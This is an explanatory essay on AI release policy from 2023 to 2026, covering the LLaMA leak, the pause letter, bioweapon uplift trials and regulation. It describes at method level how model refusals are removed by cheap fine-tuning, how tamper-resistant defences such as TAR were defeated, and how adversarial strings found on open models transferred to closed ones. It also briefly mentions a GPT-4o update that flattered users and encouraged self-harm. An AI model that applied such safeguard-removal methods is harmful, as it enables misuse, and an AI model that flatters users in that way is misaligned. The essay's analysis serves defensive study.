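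It is unclear how much ChatGPT sped up releases, because Google already had the technology and might have released a chatbot within a year or two anyway. But the timing of Bard and accounts from Google's staff suggest that ChatGPT's launch affected how carefully rivals prepared.

OpenAI's two reasons for releasing models, learning from mistakes and preparing society, call for different kinds of release. OpenAI improved DALL-E 2's filters with a few thousand users, so a developer can learn much from a small preview that puts less pressure on rivals. Preparing society requires a much larger audience, which also alarms competitors. Altman accepted that the balance of benefits and risks could shift as models grew more capable, and named an unsafe race as one of the dangers. Learning from mistakes is a reasonable policy while the mistakes do little harm and the developer can still change the model.

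### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, the day Altman's essay appeared, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files were already spreading between private computers.

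Programmers quickly built on the leaked weights. By mid-March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian developer, had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford turned the smallest version into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions, for less than $600. They used distillation, fine-tuning the model on 52,000 examples generated with one of OpenAI's closed models. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because of hosting costs and the chatbot's false statements, but left the data and code available.

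In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They criticised Meta's "seemingly minimal" protections and argued that the company should have expected the model to spread. For example, they said, ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a scammer poses as someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA wrote it. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release and what it was doing to limit abuse.

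The comparison was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse anything and had offered only for research. But it shows why the senators worried about who had the weights. They presented no evidence that anyone had used the leaked model in a crime, and scammers could write such a message without AI.

The leak is stronger evidence about gated sharing. If each approved recipient independently had a 1% chance of passing on the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four recipients, the number of outside institutions that studied GPT-2 during its staged release. With 300 recipients, it would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The 1% is only an illustration, but for any plausible figure the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. Meta also had little hope of deterring anyone, since it couldn't tell from identical copies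 who had leaked the file.

Vetting may therefore work for a few partners under contract, but a developer that gives the weights to hundreds of people should assume the weights will become public and test the model accordingly. Meta stopped relying on approval by application, and in July 2023 it published the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### The letter asking for a six-month pause

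In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time the letter became widely known, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The total later passed 30,000.

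The letter dealt with training, which comes before any decision about release. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" in which no company could safely slow down alone, so they asked everyone to stop together. That was a reasonable description of the previous four months.

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent machine-learning researchers, opposed the pause. Ng argued that it would delay benefits in education, health care and food production. He also saw no realistic way to enforce a pause without governments, and thought that governments halting a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted governments to regulate products but not research.

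Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter for a different reason. It cited their earlier paper on the dangers of large language models, but they said the letter overlooked harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that talk of all-powerful future machines distracted from the people responsible for these harms. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products did.

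The events of this period support their objection. The abuse imagery came from models much weaker than GPT-4, and a pause above that level would not have affected Stable Diffusion or LLaMA. But the objection supports doing more than the letter asked, and gives little reason to think a pause would have made present harms worse. Ng's point about enforcement was more damaging, because the signatories could not verify what happened inside a company's data centres. Some people who feared advanced AI thought the request too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about it for two decades, declined to sign and called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt.

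No leading laboratory agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk signed the letter but had already registered xAI, the AI company that later built Grok. No developer released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the following six months, so a pause might have delayed few products in that time, though it would have interrupted work on later ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately halted or delayed some training.

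## From 2023: whether safeguards survive the release of weights

Unlike the leaked LLaMA, Llama 2 came with chat versions that Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. This let researchers see how long such training lasts once outsiders have the weights.

### What travels with the weights

Developers apply filters, monitoring and account bans on their own servers, so the only safeguards included in released weights are trained refusals. The developer of a closed model can also undo a bad release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

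Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off the filters a developer publishes alongside an open model. Four of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Refusals take slightly more effort to remove. A model acquires most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Refusal training comes afterwards and mostly changes how the model responds, not what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals and leave those abilities intact.

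### The price of removing refusals

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed Llama 2's refusals with one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest version then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests and kept its general ability. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported the same result for Meta's next generation of models. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50, and the 8-billion version took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

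Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to do even this much. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models, including hundreds derived from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues report that some people have gone further and tuned open models specifically for malicious tasks.

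Refusals in an open model therefore deter only someone who downloads the official version and doesn't look for another. But removing them doesn't give the model new abilities, so the danger depends on what it could already do. Lermen and colleagues conclude that developers should assess the risks of fine-tuning before they publish weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

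Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API without releasing the weights. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that customers can use this service to remove refusals from these models too, and that the company may find this difficult to detect. A company that offers fine-tuning gives up some control, though it can still filter the altered model's answers and close the account. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning to publish weights could first let people fine-tune the model on its servers and watch what they try.

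*Beyond the Binary* warns that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards and that standard tests often miss this, so a business that adapts an open model for its own use may not know that the safeguards are weaker.

### Training a model to resist retraining

If ordinary refusals are this easy to remove, a developer might train the model to resist their removal. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They first applied a conventional safeguard that scrambles the model's internal handling of hazardous subjects. Then they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once. After each simulated attack, they changed the starting weights to make the same attack less effective.

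The procedure looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The first term is small if the model's predictions of hazardous text are still guesses after an attack, and the second is small if the model still performs well on everything else. The two λ values set the balance between them, and for biology the first term counted four times as much as the second. Without the second term, a developer could satisfy the first by filling the model with random numbers, which would make it useless.

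The team tested TAR on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which tests expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything dangerous. Random guessing scores 25%. The scores after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning for biology and 24 for each of the other two subjects.

| Subject | Score with no defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
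|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cyber security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Earlier methods had mostly failed under the same attacks. In biology, the best of them let the model recover to 61%. But TAR also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting dangerous knowledge. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against a model with TAR and 73% against one with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some common kinds of fine-tuning still weakened the defence.

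Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google then tested a later version of the TAR model and found it much less durable. They reran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only random elements such as the order of the training examples. The original results fell within their range, but the most successful run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. An average is the wrong measure of this kind of security because an attacker can try five times and keep the best result.

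An earlier version of the TAR model had a simpler weakness. When Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's usual chat format, its biology score rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any retraining, which showed that it still had the knowledge. TAR's developers fixed this in the later version, but that model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. It was also more willing to comply with other harmful requests.

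The group suspected that some of TAR's resistance came from instability in the first steps of retraining, which is a much weaker protection than the model lacking the knowledge. They suggested that developers describe such defences the way safe makers describe safes. One standard rating means only that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes.

Later work has not shown that the approach holds up. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked the defended models without further training, using well-known ways of getting round refusals. The success rate of harmful requests rose from less than 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. This is a little unfair to TAR, which its developers designed only against fine-tuning, but attackers have no reason to limit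 themselves to fine-tuning.

Developers of these defences often report that the defences survive thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best ones last only several hundred steps when others test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that estimate and treats selecting training data as more promising.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

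Tamper-resistant training is meant to hide or scramble something the model has already learned. The alternative is to remove the dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. EleutherAI had long defended publishing weights and was now looking for a way to make such releases safer.

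Their filter had two stages, because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would cost too much:

1. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It passed about 92% of them, which contained fewer than two such terms.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and decided which to remove.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document.

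The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for the others. The models trained on filtered data had far less knowledge of the hazardous topics but did about as well as the other model on tests of reading, common sense and knowledge outside biology.

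The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subjects that had been filtered out. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a rival defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

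Ten thousand training steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks on this scale cost tens of dollars. Somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. O'Brien and colleagues therefore place more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The WMDP questions and documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Nobody knows how much such a collection would help an attacker.

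Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that the user supplies. In another experiment the researchers wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models answered them well when given a passage containing each answer. A person could get the same effect by giving the model a textbook or connecting it to a search engine. Circuit breaking helped because it also disrupted the model's use of supplied hazardous text, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

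This limit matters less if the user could have found and understood the passage alone. O'Brien and colleagues make that argument about search engines. But experts search more effectively than beginners. The same may be true of models, so a model with no knowledge of a subject could be poor at searching its literature. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has tested this directly in large models.

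The same limit is useful for a closed model. The developer could train one filtered model, keep the hazardous material in a separate database and connect the two only for vetted users. With this form of trusted access, a leak of the weights would reveal much less.

The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods by adding versions of the hazardous documents that another AI system had rewritten with errors to the training data. This brought no clear improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. One explanation is that the false documents still made the model familiar enough with biology to guess well. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology test, so the group used harder subsets. A low score on such a test is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge than a high score is that it has dangerous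 skill.

Filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. Other groups removed toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn knowledge and behaviour differently. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them, but rudeness or a willingness to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact.

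### Why cyber security is harder to filter than biology

Biology suits filtering because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. A model can explain photosynthesis, help with a school exam or summarise a clinic's notes without knowing how a laboratory made a flu virus spread more easily. Filtering still disadvantages vaccine researchers and others whose work draws on similar knowledge, and *Deep Ignorance* used a filter designed to err towards removing too much.

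Software has no similar dividing line. A programmer who repairs a security flaw and an attacker who exploits it both find it by understanding what the code does. A model learns to understand code from ordinary programs, manuals and discussions of errors. A filter strict enough to remove this skill would probably ruin the model for programming, which is one of its most valuable uses. A lighter filter could remove hacking tutorials but leave the model able to work out much of their content. During an attack, the model can also get a great deal of information from the target program itself, which filtering the training data can't prevent.

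TAR lowered the cyber security score almost to chance, with a smaller loss of general ability than in biology. This seems to suggest the opposite, but the score came from multiple-choice questions, which measure factual knowledge of hacking. A model could fail them and still find flaws in a program it is given.

No experiment has settled the question, which Casper and colleagues list among 16 open problems. They ask whether filtering training data can limit skills as closely intertwined as attacking and defending computer systems, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter would rightly approve. If such abilities can emerge that way, a developer of an open-weight model that is good at finding security flaws has little to rely on except refusals, which cost a few dollars to remove.

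Biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are also a difficult case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering the training data as the preferred safeguard for them. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

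The cost of collecting data, which O'Brien's group hoped would slow attackers down, is much lower here because public databases hold many viral genomes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also notes that nobody at the time had tried even simple ways of checking whether such models still held the excluded knowledge internally, so they might have retained more of it than their answers revealed.

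### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods try to remove knowledge more precisely than a filter that discards whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the text. In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models, which is encouraging because the method has to work on models much larger than these. A developer could also teach the removed material to a version for trusted users without retraining from scratch, though this would be expensive for an outsider.

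*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps the material in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into one part of the network. After training, the developer sets that part's weights to zero. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Labelling mistakes, which any filter for billions of documents will make, also weakened it less.

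Casper and colleagues had suggested that defences might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining instead of afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this in November 2026 at the Swiss university EPFL, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

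They trained models of four sizes and measured how much medical text an attacker needed before each could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. For the largest model, with about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens with filtering alone. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model the increase was only threefold, so the method may become more effective with size. Adding suppression hurt performance in biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, somewhat more than filtering alone did, but general ability barely changed.

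Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted, but the two experiments used different criteria for a successful attack. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, perhaps long before it can answer a specialist's question. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested their model on medical questions, it still scored below the one with ordinary filtering but ended up level with one with token-level filtering.

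A developer could also avoid handing over the complete model. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping some of its layers on a server, tying it to approved hardware, or encrypting it so that it runs only on inputs the developer has prepared. But at present, attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part, few people own the special hardware, and the encryption works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. These methods would also remove much of what people want from open weights, so Casper and colleagues consider them only as steps before a full release.

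Researchers working on lasting safeguards all accept that enough retraining on enough data will defeat them. They hope to make removal require so much retraining that an attacker would do better to start with another model. Pretraining methods have made progress towards this goal for specialised knowledge, at least in small models. Researchers tested the newest methods on biology or medicine, so this work has not advanced the harder problem of cyber security.

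## 2023 and 2024: measuring what an open model adds to risk

By the end of 2023, it was clear that anyone with a model's weights could remove its refusals. It was much less clear how much harm this would cause, because people could already learn a great deal from search engines, textbooks and other models.

### The case for restricting the most capable models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommended against unrestricted release of the strongest models, though it accepted that open publication had until then done more good than harm. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and her co-authors worried about models that might soon match people at many kinds of intellectual work. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and its developer could not recall it after releasing it openly.

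Supporters of open models often pointed to ordinary software, where publishing the code usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably find many of the flaws even without the code, programmers can usually fix a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Seger and colleagues expected AI to be different because nobody fully understands how a large model works internally, so its developer may not find the cause of a fault, and many fixes are only partial. Users also have less reason to install a safety update to a model than a software update, because it often stops them doing something they want to do instead of protecting them.

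Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The method also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Few people could afford to train a large model, but running one was cheap. Seger's group estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. An attacker looking for one serious flaw in a computer network might need only a few answers from the model.

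The group called its view of attack and defence tentative, and thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet extremely dangerous. Its case for restriction therefore rested on a forecast, which drew on a warning from Anthropic, whose tests suggested that models' help with biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become substantial in two or three years. Seger and her co-authors wanted developers to assess each model rigorously, including what fine-tuning could turn it into, and to hold back the riskiest ones until society had better defences. They wanted governments to require this if developers would not do it voluntarily.

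### The case for openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in the autumn of 2023, as governments prepared for the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist Maria Ressa and Aaron Gokaslan, who had recreated GPT-2 as a student. They accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the belief that only tight private control could prevent disaster "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that hasty regulation tends to concentrate power.

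The point about scrutiny is the most persuasive, because people outside a closed company bear the consequences of its mistakes but cannot check its claims. But the statement is short and cites no evidence. Its signatories said they disagreed among themselves about how to release open models, so it gave little guidance on whether to publish a particular one. They also did not answer Seger's group, which had never argued for purely private control.

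Mark Zuckerberg made a more detailed case in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta published it alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop like Linux, the open operating system that displaced closed rivals on most servers. He openly acknowledged Meta's own interest, since it did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's platform.

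On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. He did not think closing models would keep them from hostile states, because a spy could carry the weights out on a small drive. He wrote that closing them would probably leave a few companies and America's adversaries with the best models, while universities, startups and small businesses went without.

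This argument about espionage is hard to dismiss, though it supports better security as much as it supports publication. The argument about computing power holds for only some threats. A social network with huge data centres can probably detect a small group's fake accounts, but in biology, greater resources may not help in time. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) puts the cost of recreating a virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000 for a university laboratory, and that of developing a complex vaccine against it at more than $1 billion.

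### Marginal risk in six steps

Neither side had measured how much open models added to risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to measure it. Its 25 authors included academics from several universities, as well as staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, who had reasons to favour openness.

Kapoor and his co-authors define marginal risk relative to a baseline that the analyst names, such as older technology or closed models. A study might show that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, and a critic might reply that the same information is on Wikipedia. Both could be right without showing whether the model makes an attack more likely. To settle such disputes, Kapoor's team set out six steps. The table applies them to attackers using a model to find software security flaws automatically,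 a threat the team worked through in full.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or governments search for flaws to exploit. |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Skilled attackers already use automated tools, such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program odd inputs until it fails. They need only one flaw. |
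| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm now? | Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections. |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | What have open models made easier? | There was no known case of attackers succeeding this way. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse but struggle to tell it from legitimate testing. |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Can defenders adapt? | Yes. Language models had already extended the reach of a widely used fuzzer, and could also watch running systems for attacks. |
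| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to stay true? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not sharply favour attackers. |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because unskilled users could already make them on ordinary laptops and phones. Better defences would have to target the specialised versions of the models and the sites that spread the images.

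They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. The studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered. An incomplete study could still be correct, but it could not show on its own that open models had increased the risk.

Nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights, so in the fourth step, finding no known cases is poor evidence that there are none. The low rating for software flaws also depended on the assumptions in the sixth step, which needed rechecking by 2026 because models had become much better at finding flaws.

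Kapoor and his co-authors did not offer the framework as a rule for deciding on releases. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of publishing a model, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Two tests of help with biological attacks

Two organisations published experiments on biological weapons in January 2024. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton and colleagues had twelve teams of three play terrorists or mercenaries planning an attack, with three teams on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Eight experts in biology or security then scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

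Plans from the teams with models averaged 3.30, and those from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64, where researchers usually look for less than 0.05). No plan was good enough to carry out. RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. RAND added a team skilled at getting around refusals, and it scored 5.24, the highest of any team, mostly because its members read scientific papers carefully. However, only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Two further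 teams with little knowledge of biology or language models did badly even with access to a model.

One of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users gave up and went back to Google. This was a more serious limitation for the debate over open weights, because the test partly measured safeguards that someone with an open model could have removed.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists in the GPT-4 half used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know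 which participants had used a model scored the answers out of ten.

Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Testing many differences makes it more likely that some will look real by chance, so the correction raises the standard of evidence for each one. OpenAI acknowledged that the accuracy gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

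Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics thought the correction inappropriate. He adds that with more participants, the same differences could have been significant in either study. He also notes that participants who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, which hid partial progress. OpenAI pointed out that the usual statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

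The biologists, who gained more, had the version without refusals, which is closest to what an attacker with open weights would use. But they also knew more biology, so the experiment cannot show which of the two explains the larger gain. Neither study tested whether anyone could make a weapon. OpenAI found that detailed instructions for dangerous work were already easy to find online and suspected that laboratory skill was the bigger obstacle. This is consistent with a database cited by RAND of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero.

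### Later trials

Warnings grew stronger in 2025. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that existing models could already guide a motivated person towards building a weapon. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach the high-risk class in its safety framework. Examples of worrying answers can show that a model gives useful guidance, but a comparison group is needed to show whether people would have failed without the model.

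Two controlled studies published in February 2026 reached very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested beginners on computer-based biology tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 out of 1 on a test of practical virology questions, and from 0.167 to 0.778 on one coding task. With a model's help, beginners often came close to or beat human experts.

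Hong, Kleinman and colleagues studied the question in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used harmless stand-ins and received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off.

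Only four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the group without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models did seem to help with some of the work. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

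Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

The two studies suggest that models became good at supplying knowledge before they could replace laboratory practice. A beginner with an open model in 2025 was unlikely to produce a virus. The laboratory trial is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who may lack only the knowledge a model can supply, and it used models that developers have since surpassed. This kind of evidence is also slow to arrive. The results came out six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already in use.

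### When small additions accumulate

The total risk can grow in the way Bengio and colleagues warned, because each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose each release raises the risk of some harm by 3% over the previous one. After ten releases the risk is 34% higher than at the start (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and after twenty it is 81% higher, although no single release looked important. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review periodically whether the total risk has grown enough to change the threshold for release.

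Something like this may have happened in biology. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss added little compared with them. But the best models on that test were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert, so open models as a group had improved a lot.

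This objection applies mainly when marginal risk is used carelessly. Kapoor's group let analysts choose their baseline, and an analyst who always compares new models with the tools that existed before any of them will see the whole increase in risk. Better defences can also lower the total risk between releases. The objection is strong when each developer uses the most recent rival model as the baseline, which is tempting because it gives the smallest marginal risk.

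Developers can combine the marginal comparison with an absolute threshold. Suppose they agree that risk must never rise more than 20% above its starting level. If each release raises risk by 3%, the first six stay under the limit (1.03⁶ ≈ 1.19) and the seventh exceeds it (1.03⁷ ≈ 1.23), even though it adds the same 3% as the others. The framework by Tse's group takes a similar approach. A developer suspends the release of any model that crosses a "red line" for a particular danger, and compares the model with frontier closed models to decide how much testing it needs.

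The two tests can still conflict. If one developer ignores an absolute threshold and publishes a dangerous model, a second developer who withholds a similar model gives up that model's benefits and protects almost nobody. The threshold therefore does the most good when it stops the first model to cross it, which requires nearly every capable developer to observe it. Developers must also be able to measure whether a model crosses the threshold. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

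### The US government chooses to monitor

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised a letter to the department. As Mozilla (2024) reported, the signatories urged the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

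The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report and published it in July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's essay. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting the weights then available or to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It advised the government to gather evidence on the risks, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access to future weights.

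The recommendation fitted the evidence at the time, since the best experiments had found small effects or none. Its weakness was that governments cannot effectively restrict a model after it is published, so the approach works only if weaker models or tests before release give enough warning of danger. Zhang also points out that governments had called restriction one of the strongest safeguards available but had not set up a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

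### California's SB 1047

California came much closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. Its final version covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and be able to shut the model down completely.

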